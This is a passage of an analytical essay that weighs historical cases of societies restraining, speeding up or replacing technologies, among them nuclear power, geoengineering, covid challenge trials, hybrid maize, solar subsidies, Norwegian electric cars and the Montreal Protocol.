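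Evidence on geoengineering was still thin in 2026. At the end of 2024, Undark described a field limited to computer models and a handful of small outdoor experiments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) judged existing governance unfit for the wider job of keeping people, technology and the climate secure together. In June 2026, scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) warned against uncoordinated injections "with no governance framework" and complained that nobody had rigorously modelled the different ways of carrying them out.

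But the absence of deployment is weak evidence of restraint. Korzekwa isn't surprised that no one has deployed the particles, since they would work within months or years and the harm from warming is not yet very great. A government can wait and still have the option later. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* goes further and calls the effects of climate change on human societies marginal so far. The missing experiments are better evidence, because they would have been cheap and some scientists wanted to do them, but other people stopped them.

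### Nuclear power in four countries

Nuclear power is a better test because neighbouring countries with similar incomes made opposite choices about it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) compares four of these countries.

France embraced nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government announced a huge programme to build nuclear plants without a public or parliamentary debate. Protesters had much less success than in other countries, and France came to generate about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

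Italy rejected nuclear power by popular vote. In a 1987 referendum prompted by the Chernobyl disaster, the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each of three questions, and by 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion and began planning new reactors. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan in another referendum. Italy had still not reopened or built a plant when Heninger wrote in 2023.

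Germany changed its policy on nuclear power several times. Local opposition to a plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement and helped to produce the Green Party, and no company began building a reactor after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided on a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government later reversed. After the Fukushima accident set off huge protests, Merkel decided to close all the plants by 2022. The war in Ukraine delayed the last closures until April 2023.

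Germany closed about half its nuclear plants. A study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by Heninger, put the extra operating costs at $1.6 billion a year and the climate damage at $1.8 billion, and estimated that dirtier air caused 1,100 additional deaths a year. By comparison, Germany saved about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risk.

Germany and Italy are strong cases because they closed nuclear plants that already worked. Most of a reactor's cost is in building it, and that money had already been spent. Running the plants for longer would have made their owners a profit and given many other people cleaner air. Neither a failed technology nor a lack of customers can explain the closures.

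The comparison with France is slightly less exact because France had no oil of its own and its government could commit the country to nuclear power without a vote, so it had a stronger motive and fewer obstacles. But these differences hardly weaken the case that politics mattered. If a referendum can end nuclear power in one country and the lack of one can help it reach 70% of electricity in France, the technology did not settle the outcome by itself.

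The United States largely stopped building nuclear power plants without banning them. Protesters defeated a proposed plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and local campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. These never won a national ban, but regulators imposed increasingly strict safety rules, costs rose sharply and new orders largely stopped. By early 2023, only two reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished or nearly finished, although older plants still supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. Heninger doesn't know whether activists deliberately used regulation to stop construction or regulators just had little reason to care whether plants were built.

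### Did safety rules make American reactors ten times as expensive?

Korzekwa says safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. If so, the United States held nuclear power back almost as firmly as Italy did, though less openly.

The figure seems to come from Heninger's comparison of reactors begun in the late 1970s with those begun in the 1960s. The later ones cost nine times as much and took 2.4 times as long to build. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives the same ninefold rise, from $1,000 or less per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. But this is the total increase, so blaming all of it on oversight would require showing that nothing else made reactors more expensive.

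Regulation made nuclear plants much more expensive to build. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators applied many new requirements to plants that were already half-built, so crews had to tear out finished work while other crews waited. IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

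The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made things worse. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that reactors under construction at the time and finished afterwards had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier reactors, even without interest. The two figures can't simply be multiplied to get a total of nearly eight, close to Korzekwa's ten, because the second includes everything that went wrong on those projects, and many of the reactors were already subject to the rules behind the first.

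Engineers who have broken down the costs find a smaller direct role for regulation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues began with 61 cost accounts for a standard Westinghouse plant in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020). Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The last edition of the government database they used attributed this to a combination of causes, including new safety rules, owners' reactions to them, constant redesign and low morale.

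To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed about 30% of the growth in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction. IFP applies this figure to whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the figure covers a longer period and a structure whose direct costs made up only 3–4% of a plant's total. It also leaves out less direct effects of regulation. Most of the growth in the building's cost came after 1987, when Westinghouse introduced, partly for safety, a new cooling system that needed much thicker steel.

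The regulator's share is similar in a newer model. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical American plants that opened in 1987, one well run and one typical. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. In the model, the regulator caused 22.2% of the difference, and the companies that designed and managed the project caused 40.6%. Some of the inputs are assumptions, including that the regulator was to blame for all rework due to unfinished designs. Both plants also had to meet the rules of the 1980s, so the model can't show how much those rules added to the cost of a well-run plant, which is important for Korzekwa's claim.

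Other countries' experience suggests that American nuclear construction costs didn't have to rise so far. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that the American increase was unusual and that South Korean costs fell continuously. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argue that the study uses selective data and leaves out interest, which matters a great deal for a project that takes ten years. IFP adds that the Korean figures come from the utility and that nobody has independently audited them.

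Countries' nuclear industries also differ in more than regulation. Liu says in *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power* that American companies built every plant differently, whereas France standardised. French costs stayed stable within each design and rose when the builders moved to a larger, more complicated one. In China, costs generally fell, which Liu attributes mainly to domestic suppliers replacing foreign ones.

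Together, these studies suggest that regulation was a major cause and may well have more than doubled the cost of a plant, but none of them supports a tenfold increase.

Korzekwa also argues that if protests and rules reduce the number of plants, builders get less practice and costs stay high. Lang (2017) calculates that nuclear power might now cost about a tenth as much if costs had kept falling at their early rate. That assumes the early trend could have continued for decades, which Eash-Gates and colleagues give a reason to doubt. They looked at four standard American designs and found that costs rose for all of them as companies built more. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

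Cost is enough to explain why American companies build so few reactors today. Kemp and Van Doren (2022) estimate that, at recent construction costs, a new nuclear plant could compete with a new gas plant on cost only with a carbon tax averaging at least $265 a tonne over the gas plant's life. The federal government is not trying to stop companies from building reactors, either. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank that opposes the subsidies, reports that the Trump administration is expanding a Biden-era programme that supports nuclear power. Past restraint probably helped make American reactors so expensive, but it is hard to call the present situation restraint.

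### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect the volunteers, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. Doctors have long run such trials, sometimes appallingly. Between 1954 and 1971, researchers at the Willowbrook School in New York infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis.

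Scandals of this kind led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which created institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether American research on people is ethical. These boards have approved dozens of challenge trials, for diseases such as malaria, cholera and influenza. But no covid challenge trial began until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way, even though a group called 1DaySooner had found 38,000 people willing to take part.

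AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) blames the incentives of review boards. The public will blame a board for approving a study that kills a volunteer, but researchers get the credit if an approved study leads to a great discovery, and hardly anyone notices if a board delays or refuses a good study. Boards don't have to justify their decisions, and researchers can't appeal against them. Government auditors mostly check the paperwork, which encourages boards to demand more of it. A company that went ahead without approval would lose its standing with doctors and regulators.

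This is a plausible account of why boards are cautious, but Heninger doesn't name any board that refused or delayed a covid challenge trial. Some researchers and companies may never have asked for approval. In early 2020 there was no reliable treatment for covid, so a careful doctor might have hesitated even without pressure from a board.

It is also unclear how much time challenge trials would have saved. Heninger estimates two months, assuming researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. But they have to produce the virus to medical standards and find a dose that makes volunteers only mildly ill, which he says usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, or eight at the fastest. If researchers had started in March 2020 and taken eight months, the challenge trial would have begun in November, when the ordinary trials were finishing, and produced results in January.

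He also considers a faster plan, exposing volunteers directly to people with covid. It might have shown which vaccines worked by May 2020, but he calls it very speculative, and manufacturers might not have been able to make doses any sooner. Other estimates also vary widely. A study described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated the time saved at one to eight months, while *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that challenge trials might not have accelerated vaccines at all.

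Heninger estimates that if they had saved two months, the United States could have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. This estimate divides the total cost of the pandemic evenly by month. When he instead compares deaths before and after vaccination began, he estimates 20,000 lives saved.

The vaccine makers' share is harder to work out, and the two AI Impacts researchers disagree about it. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by starting sales two months earlier. Korzekwa doubts that they could have captured the value, because demand wasn't changing that quickly and buyers would have needed roughly the same number of doses two months later.

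At most, then, the boards delayed a method of testing for about a year. The vaccines themselves arrived with unusual speed.

### Nuclear weapons and Tokugawa guns

Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are a harder test of restraint than geoengineering or vaccine trials, because the government that pays for the weapons also gets the military advantage. Maas counts about 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. South Africa got furthest of those that gave up, building six bombs before dismantling them around 1990.

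The count includes programmes that governments only considered, and dropping an idea takes far less restraint than dismantling a bomb. States also stopped for different reasons. Several could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and some came under heavy pressure from that ally to stop. Others ran short of money or changed governments. Maas notes that political infighting, rather than principle, delayed India's programme. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, so the world as a whole did not give up the technology. Still, many governments have lived for decades without a weapon they could probably have built, despite the competition between states that is supposed to make such choices impossible.

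Japan's supposed rejection of guns is a more famous example but a much weaker one. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. In the popular account, the Japanese used guns on a huge scale in their civil wars and then gave them up for the sword. Critics say the shoguns controlled the making and ownership of guns without abolishing them, and that farmers kept using them against animals that ate their crops.

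Even if the popular version were right, it would be weak evidence that societies give up useful technologies. The shoguns had won the civil wars and faced few foreign threats for most of the period. Their rivals had the most to gain from more guns. Keeping weapons from potential rebels is ordinary self-interest, and it would not meet AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation.

### Are there more cases than we know of, or fewer?

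Maas thinks that surveys like his probably undercount restraint. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built and the arms-control treaties that failed, but projects cancelled at the planning stage get little attention, if they leave any record at all. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, which he says leads them to misread decisions that officials made because of risks, treaties or public pressure.

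He is right about the bias, which also weakens Suleyman's list of 24 technologies. But it is hard to say what the missing cases would look like. A project that left no trace probably ended early, before anyone had spent much money on it or knew whether it would work. Many of the missing cases may therefore be bad ideas that people were sensible to drop.

The opposite error is to count every unused technology as a sacrifice. Maas accepts that some of his examples ended because officials thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the AI Impacts cases is whether anyone in a position to act could have captured the value. If geoengineering is worth trillions to the world but perhaps $10 billion a year to the country that pays for it, the failure to deploy it looks more like the usual difficulty of funding a public good than like self-denial.

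These arguments mostly concern how common restraint is, which neither survey can establish. One good case is enough to show that restraint is possible. It needs a technology that worked, someone who had the power to use it and would have gained by doing so, and evidence that they or others stopped it because of its dangers.

| Case | Who acted | Who would have profited | How long it lasted | What else could explain it |
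|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Climate scientists, funders, environmental groups | Large countries, by far less than the world as a whole | Publishing taboo until 2006; experiments blocked since 2010 | For deployment, little cost to waiting |
| Nuclear power, Italy | Voters | Plant owners and electricity customers | From 1990 to at least 2023 | Very little |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Governments, under pressure from protesters | Plant owners and electricity customers | No new construction after 1982; last plants closed in 2023 | Very little, for the closures |
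| Nuclear power, United States | Regulators and local campaigners | Utilities, if costs had stayed low | Hardly any new reactors since 1978 | Poor management, varied designs, cheap gas |
| Covid challenge trials | Ethics boards, perhaps | Vaccine makers, perhaps | About a year | Long preparation, no reliable treatment |
| Nuclear weapons programmes | Governments | The same governments | Often decades | Allies' protection and pressure, cost |
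| Tokugawa guns | The shoguns | Their rivals | About 250 years, in the popular version | Peace, and the shoguns' own interests |

Italy and Germany are the clearest examples of societies holding back a useful technology that was within reach. The blocked geoengineering experiments also count, though they show restraint on research rather than on use. Some of the abandoned weapons programmes probably count too, but a historian would have to examine each government's reasons to say which. American nuclear power is a mixed case. The covid trials are doubtful because it isn't clear that they would have finished any sooner, and Tokugawa Japan isn't an example.

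These cases also don't refute the determinists' strongest claim. In each, people gave up something valuable but had another way to get much of what it offered. Italy and Germany could replace nuclear power by burning coal and gas or importing electricity. A state without nuclear weapons could often rely on an ally that had them. Governments that do without geoengineering can still cut emissions, or put off the decision.

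## Can governments speed up a technology or replace it with a safer one?

Governments have sped up some technologies and replaced others with safer ones. German electricity customers paid extra for solar power for years, and solar panels became cheap worldwide. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But governments have also promoted technologies that failed, including a computer network that was never built and synthetic fuels that proved unnecessary. It is hard to prove that policy caused the successes, because companies and buyers often had their own reasons to adopt the technology.

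### Who spread hybrid maize?

Economists know hybrid maize especially well because American officials estimated every year how much of each state's maize crop was hybrid. To make the seed, breeders fertilise maize with its own pollen for several generations, which produces weak but uniform lines. Crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some of the resulting hybrids yield more than ordinary maize. In 1918 Donald Jones, of Connecticut's public agricultural experiment station, suggested crossing two of these hybrids with each other, which made the seed cheap enough to sell.

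Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to adoption figures for 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Each curve is described by a starting date, a speed (its steepness, *b*) and a ceiling (the eventual share of hybrids). The starting date is the year when hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling. Getting from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*b* years, which is the figure in the third column below.

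| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling, as a share of maize acreage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Pennsylvania | 1939 | 9 | 95% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 13 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 10 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 9 | 80% |

Georgia's farmers adopted hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa's, and for most of that time they had no suitable seed to buy. Hybrids bred for Iowa's growing season often did badly further south, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Griliches therefore explained when adoption began in each region by where seed companies expected to make money.

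Hybrid seed companies went first to places where maize covered the most farmland, because a salesman could sell more seed for each mile he drove. When Griliches grouped districts by the year they started, maize density had a correlation of –0.82 with the starting date. Grouping by the outcome tends to inflate a correlation, and in the ungrouped data he couldn't separate the effect of density from that of closeness to areas that already had hybrids. His simpler evidence was that the key invention came from Connecticut, but the commercial boom began in Iowa, where the market was.

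Farmers also adopted the seed faster where it was more profitable. The size of their maize fields and their yields before hybrids explained 61% to 69% of the variation in adoption speed, depending on the version of the test.

Government still played a substantial part in the spread of hybrid maize. Experiment stations gave companies breeding lines and sometimes whole hybrids, which made it cheaper to enter a new area. Griliches attributes the fact that hybrids spread north sooner than south partly to early work by the Wisconsin and Minnesota stations. He tried to measure the stations' contribution from their spending and the number of lines they released, but failed. Because stations did most of their work in good maize country, his measure of the market also partly reflects public research.

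One district in Florida shows what public research could do by itself. It had hybrid seed before any of its neighbours, mainly because of one breeder at the state's experiment station, but the seed didn't spread from there as it did from districts with large markets.

Some states slowed things down. Griliches reports that they used police powers to keep out large seed companies from elsewhere and protect local producers.

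### Did the Department of Agriculture oversell it?

Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, doubts that profit led the first farmers to buy hybrid seed. In Iowa's field trials between 1926 and 1933, hybrids yielded about 9% more than ordinary maize, or four to six extra bushels an acre. A $6 bushel of seed planted two acres. With maize selling for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, the seed had to add about nine bushels an acre to pay for itself.

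He argues that publicity persuaded them instead. Henry A. Wallace, who founded the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and kept a financial interest in the company. His department devoted its widely distributed 1936 yearbook to plant and animal breeding, and a headline in it claimed that hybrids raised yields by up to 35%.

But Sutch's calculation uses some of the worst prices of the Depression. By 1935 maize was selling for roughly 65 cents a bushel, so a farmer needed fewer than five extra bushels to break even, and a good farmer could expect that many. Pioneer also reduced the risk by offering some farmers free seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. And hybrids made up only 6% of Iowa's maize in 1935, so publicity before then can explain only a small part of the switch to hybrids.

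The big increases came after the drought of 1936. One seed company's president recalled that hybrids yielded about twice as much as other maize in many areas that year. Iowa's hybrid share rose by 21 percentage points the next year. Sutch admits that he can't separate the yearbook's effect from the drought's, and the drought itself seems to have accelerated adoption mainly after a delay of several years.

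For a cleaner estimate of what public research achieved, Kantor and Whalley (2019), in *Research Proximity and Productivity*, studied the experiment stations that opened at existing agricultural colleges in the late nineteenth century. Nobody had chosen the colleges' sites with the stations in mind. Land near a new station became more productive than land further away, and the advantage lasted for about 20 years before it began to fade. They attribute the fading to cars, telephones and extension services, which brought discoveries to more distant farms.

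Extension is publicly funded advice for farmers. According to Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 made it a national system run jointly by federal, state and local governments. If Kantor and Whalley are right, extension helped to spread the benefits of research. But the gap between farms near research stations and those farther away would also have closed if the stations' later discoveries had been less useful to nearby farms, so we can't tell from this pattern alone how much extension contributed.

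Public advice didn't always favour the new technology. *The Cornbelt's Last Open Pollinated Corn* studies an early extension agent who taught farmers to choose and keep their own seed, a practice that hybrids later made useless. It also notes that historians have linked extension work to changes that favoured white and wealthier farmers.

The stations' influence on wheat appears to have been limited. According to *The Location of Agricultural Research and the Direction of Agricultural Innovation*, varieties bred at the agricultural colleges covered only 10–17% of the land planted with varieties developed since the colleges opened.

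For maize, the most likely explanation is that public research made hybrids available earlier and influenced where they arrived first, while profit determined how quickly they spread from there. The government mostly changed the speed of adoption. Companies might still have developed hybrids without the public research stations, but by Griliches's account, they had little to build on before 1920.

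### Germany's expensive solar panels

Solar power needed more help because early panels were a poor investment. Under the feed-in tariff that Germany introduced in 2000, grid companies had to take the electricity from a solar installation and pay a fixed price for 20 years. A household could work out what the panels would earn before buying them, and a bank could lend against that income. As panels got cheaper, the government reduced the price offered to new installations. Electricity customers covered the cost through a surcharge on their bills.

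This created a large market almost at once. Clean Energy Wire reports that German solar capacity grew more than sixfold in five years. Manufacturers responded with bigger factories and better equipment, and their unit costs fell as they produced more.

Germany's early solar power was very expensive. Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016) puts the annual cost at about €10 billion for roughly 40 gigawatts of panels. Germany was paying nearly 50 cents a kilowatt-hour for power from panels installed before 2009, compared with 10 cents for new ones. At the average price of 30 cents, €10 billion would have bought about 33 billion kilowatt-hours, which suggests that the €10 billion is the total bill. The extra cost was then somewhat lower, since the electricity was worth perhaps 3 or 4 cents a kilowatt-hour on the wholesale market.

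Energy Transition compares the cost of Germany's solar subsidies with the €12.5 billion the country spent on development aid in 2014, because poorer countries gained so much from cheap panels. But a country that pays to bring down a technology's cost can still lose the industry. German manufacturers gained much less because Chinese companies, attracted by the subsidies, undercut them with panels made at far lower cost.

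The cost of solar modules fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed about 60% of that fall to policies that expanded the market. They first estimated the savings from changes such as more efficient cells and cheaper silicon, then traced those changes to research, larger factories and experience. The 60% includes the effect of policies around the world, such as those of Japan and the United States, so Germany's share must be smaller. The estimate also assumes that the market would have grown very little without these policies, which is reasonable for rooftop panels in 2005 but less so for satellites or remote telephone masts, where solar power was already cost-effective.

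Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, modelled competition among solar panel manufacturers and found that subsidies for buyers led manufacturers to invest in better technology. One country's subsidies therefore increased adoption in others, so counting only the panels on German roofs would miss much of the effect of Germany's subsidies.

Subsidies can do less to lower the cost of installation, which depends on local firms. *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* finds that American installers reduced their costs mostly by learning from one another. That is a good reason for public support, because when a firm pays to gain experience, some of the benefit goes to its competitors. But the paper estimates that California's subsidies increased the number of installers by only 9% and installations by 4%.

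### Norway's electric cars

Norway taxes most new cars heavily, so it could make electric ones cheap by leaving them untaxed. It lifted the registration tax on them in 1990, initially as a temporary measure, and exempted them from the 25% value-added tax in 2001. Drivers of electric cars could also park for free, use toll roads without charge and drive in bus lanes, though the government later cut back many of these benefits. Since 2023, buyers have paid value-added tax on the part of an electric car's price above 500,000 kroner.

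For twenty years these measures achieved very little. Electric cars still made up less than 1% of new sales in 2010, because the available models were small and slow and had a short range. The measures were partly meant to help Norwegian manufacturers, but the best known, Think, went bankrupt in 2011. Then foreign companies began selling electric cars that people wanted, and the same tax breaks suddenly had an effect. In 2025 about 96% of new cars sold in Norway were fully electric, compared with about 17% in the European Union.

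Norway's wealth and cheap hydroelectricity must explain some of that gap. Sweden is also rich and has plenty of low-carbon electricity, yet only about a third of its new cars were electric. Denmark taxes cars heavily but gives electric ones a large discount, and about two-thirds of its new cars were electric. The comparison suggests that Norway's taxes caused much of the gap, though it doesn't show exactly how much.

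*Network Externality and Subsidy Structure in Two-Sided Markets* (Springel, 2021) estimated how subsidies affected electric car sales in Norway between 2010 and 2015. Every 100 million kroner spent on making the cars cheaper led to 387 additional sales, or about 260,000 kroner per car. The same sum spent on charging stations led to 835 additional sales, though that advantage shrank as spending rose. The cost per additional car is high because most of the money went to people who would have bought an electric car anyway.

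Norway got people to switch to electric cars faster than any other country. But it could do this only because companies had already developed good batteries with money from much larger markets. A small country can't do the same with a technology that nobody else is developing.

### How the Montreal Protocol replaced CFCs

CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, needed a different kind of policy. They were cheap, stable and safe to breathe in normal use, so buyers gained nothing by switching. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and break down, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding the Earth from ultraviolet light.

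The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. This was fairly easy, since manufacturers could use other propellants or a simple pump. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and foam was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely, because it had little reason to develop a more expensive chemical that nobody would be required to buy.

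In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling dramatically every spring. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Researchers hadn't yet firmly established that CFCs were causing the loss, so the treaty required regular reviews of the science and the available substitutes. Governments could then tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 the industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

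Producers' commercial interests helped governments replace CFCs. Many companies could make CFCs, but only a few had the money and chemists to develop replacements, which would sell for more. American producers also feared national rules that would not apply to their European competitors. The American companies publicly backed international limits in 1986, and DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

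The government's calculation was just as favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country joined in, the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Few international problems offer one large country such a high return for acting alone.

Production could still move to countries outside the treaty, so members stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped importing products that contained them. As more countries joined, the market shrank for those that stayed out.

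Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and also wanted refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay the additional cost of switching, such as the cost of converting a factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty also gave them a financial reason to join. It is difficult to say whether the restrictions or the fund mattered more, because they were introduced so close together.

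Countries have now phased out about 99% of the substances covered by the Montreal Protocol's original controls. Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world where production of these substances kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. Some governments would surely have acted before then, so the simulation overstates how much damage the treaty prevented. But without some kind of regulation, the market would probably not have abandoned CFCs.

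Many companies first switched to HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the protocol in 2016 to reduce those too. Enforcement has had gaps. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, which suggests that the monitoring worked, although it caught the problem late.

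### A network, a fuel and a terminal

The Soviet Union had the scientists and the central authority to build a national computer network. In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who led a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed one that would link thousands of factories and offices to regional centres and a main centre in Moscow, so that planners could manage the whole economy with it. The project, OGAS, never got the money it needed, and in 1970 the country's leaders approved only a much weaker version.

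Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames rivalry within the state for the Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network. The finance ministry and the statistical agency competed for control, and ministries didn't want a network that would reveal what they were actually doing. The ministries built separate systems that often couldn't exchange data. Soviet computers were also behind American ones, so a united government might have failed as well. Still, a policy is harder to carry out when it depends on people who would lose power if it succeeded.

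Congress created the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after two oil crises, to help companies make liquid fuel and gas from coal and oil shale. The law set production targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992, and allowed for up to $88 billion in support. Oil prices then fell, and Congress abolished the corporation at the end of 1985, when the projects it supported were producing only a tiny fraction of the target.

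The plants backed by the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation had nearly all of Collingridge's warning signs, including long lead times, huge units and heavy capital costs. Solar panels had none of these, so a manufacturer could improve its next batch within months, while a synthetic fuel company had to commit billions to a plant that would be profitable only if oil stayed expensive. Unlike many failed programmes, the corporation was closed before it had spent most of its money, because Congress ended it early.

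France's Minitel was a success by almost any measure. In the early 1980s the state telephone company began giving subscribers a free terminal in place of a paper directory. It charged for other companies' services through the telephone bill and gave those companies a share of the revenue. Giving away terminals created customers for these companies, whose services gave people a reason to use the terminals. At its peak the system had more than six million terminals. People could use them to book trains, check their bank accounts and chat with strangers years before most of them had heard of the internet.

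By the late 1990s this success had become a problem. French companies earned good money from Minitel and had little reason to rebuild their services for the web, where they had no equally convenient way to charge users. In 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel might hold back new applications. About 14% of people in France used the internet in 2000, compared with 27% in Britain and 30% in Germany.

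Minitel may not fully explain that. Spain had no comparable system, and its share was also about 14%. France had largely caught up by 2010, so any lock-in lasted years rather than decades. It was probably worth accepting in exchange for more than a decade of services that other countries lacked, but the telephone company could have reduced it by making the network easier to connect to others.

### The first customer for computing

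The American government paid for the early, expensive part of computing's learning curve, as German electricity customers did for solar power, though it was mainly trying to build weapons and reach the moon. The army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, during the Second World War. According to Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), military and space programmes bought all the integrated circuits American companies sold in 1962, at about $50 each. Private customers took over as the chips became cheaper. By 1968 the average price was $2.33, and the government's share had fallen to 37%.

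The US government paid for much of the early research on AI. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency supported laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and it later funded the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Governments could also slow the field down, as Britain did when it sharply cut its support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973.

In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that governments are still speeding up technologies, including AI. They reject the common view that technology advances faster than lawmakers can respond. Canada and France adopted national strategies to promote AI, Britain offered tax breaks, and in 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new research institutes. Even the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission proposed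 it, was meant to give people the confidence to use AI and encourage companies to develop it.

The paper is right that governments chose to promote AI and that rules can speed adoption by making customers less nervous, but its title claims too much. By 2023 companies were spending so much that $140 million of public money would hardly have changed how fast AI advanced. Governments had far more influence when they were the main customers for chips and the main employers of researchers. Promoting a technology can therefore reduce a government's power to steer it, because the government matters less once private demand takes over.

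### Would the market have chosen these technologies anyway?

A sceptic could say that governments only look effective when they back a technology that would have succeeded anyway. Hybrid maize paid farmers well, electric cars improved everywhere, and chips had obvious commercial uses. When a government backed a technology the market didn't want, as with synthetic fuels, the effort failed.

Sceptics are largely right that, with maize and chips, the government sped up technologies that companies would probably have developed in time. But an earlier start can be valuable in itself, and it may also decide which version of a technology wins when costs fall steeply as production grows. Solar power is harder for sceptics to explain. Hardly any household would have paid 50 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2005 to make panels cheap by 2020, because the savings would have gone to strangers. Someone else might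 have paid eventually, but companies had known how to make solar cells since the 1950s without creating a mass market.

CFCs are the clearest exception. Buyers had chosen them, but they harmed people who neither bought nor sold them. Governments had to make CFCs unavailable before safer substitutes could attract enough buyers. DuPont's behaviour supports this, because the company scaled back its search for substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and stepped it up again when the threat returned.

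The successful programmes also let people adopt the technology gradually. Farmers could try hybrid seed on half their land, households could buy a few solar panels, and companies could replace CFCs in one product at a time. People quickly found out whether the technology worked, and they usually gained by adopting it or got help with the cost. OGAS offered its users less independence, and the synthetic fuel plants needed enormous commitments before anyone could know what oil would cost.

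These conditions don't guarantee a good choice. Minitel met them and still became an obstacle, and the first replacements for CFCs warmed the climate. The conditions are also easier to recognise afterwards. In 2005 a critic could have called German solar power an overpriced technology kept alive by subsidies, and would have been right about the price. The German government had a safeguard that the Synthetic Fuels Corporation lacked, because it could lower the tariff for the next buyer whenever costs changed, without abandoning a half-built plant.

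## Does education change which technologies spread and how people use them?

Education speeds up the adoption of some technologies, and a large supply of skilled workers can change which ones companies develop. The evidence that teaching people about a technology changes how they use it is much weaker. Schools and universities influence adoption by changing what people know and can do, which takes longer than changing prices with subsidies or restricting products with bans. The effects of education are also hard to measure because rich places tend to have both better schools and newer machines.

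### Catching up with the frontier

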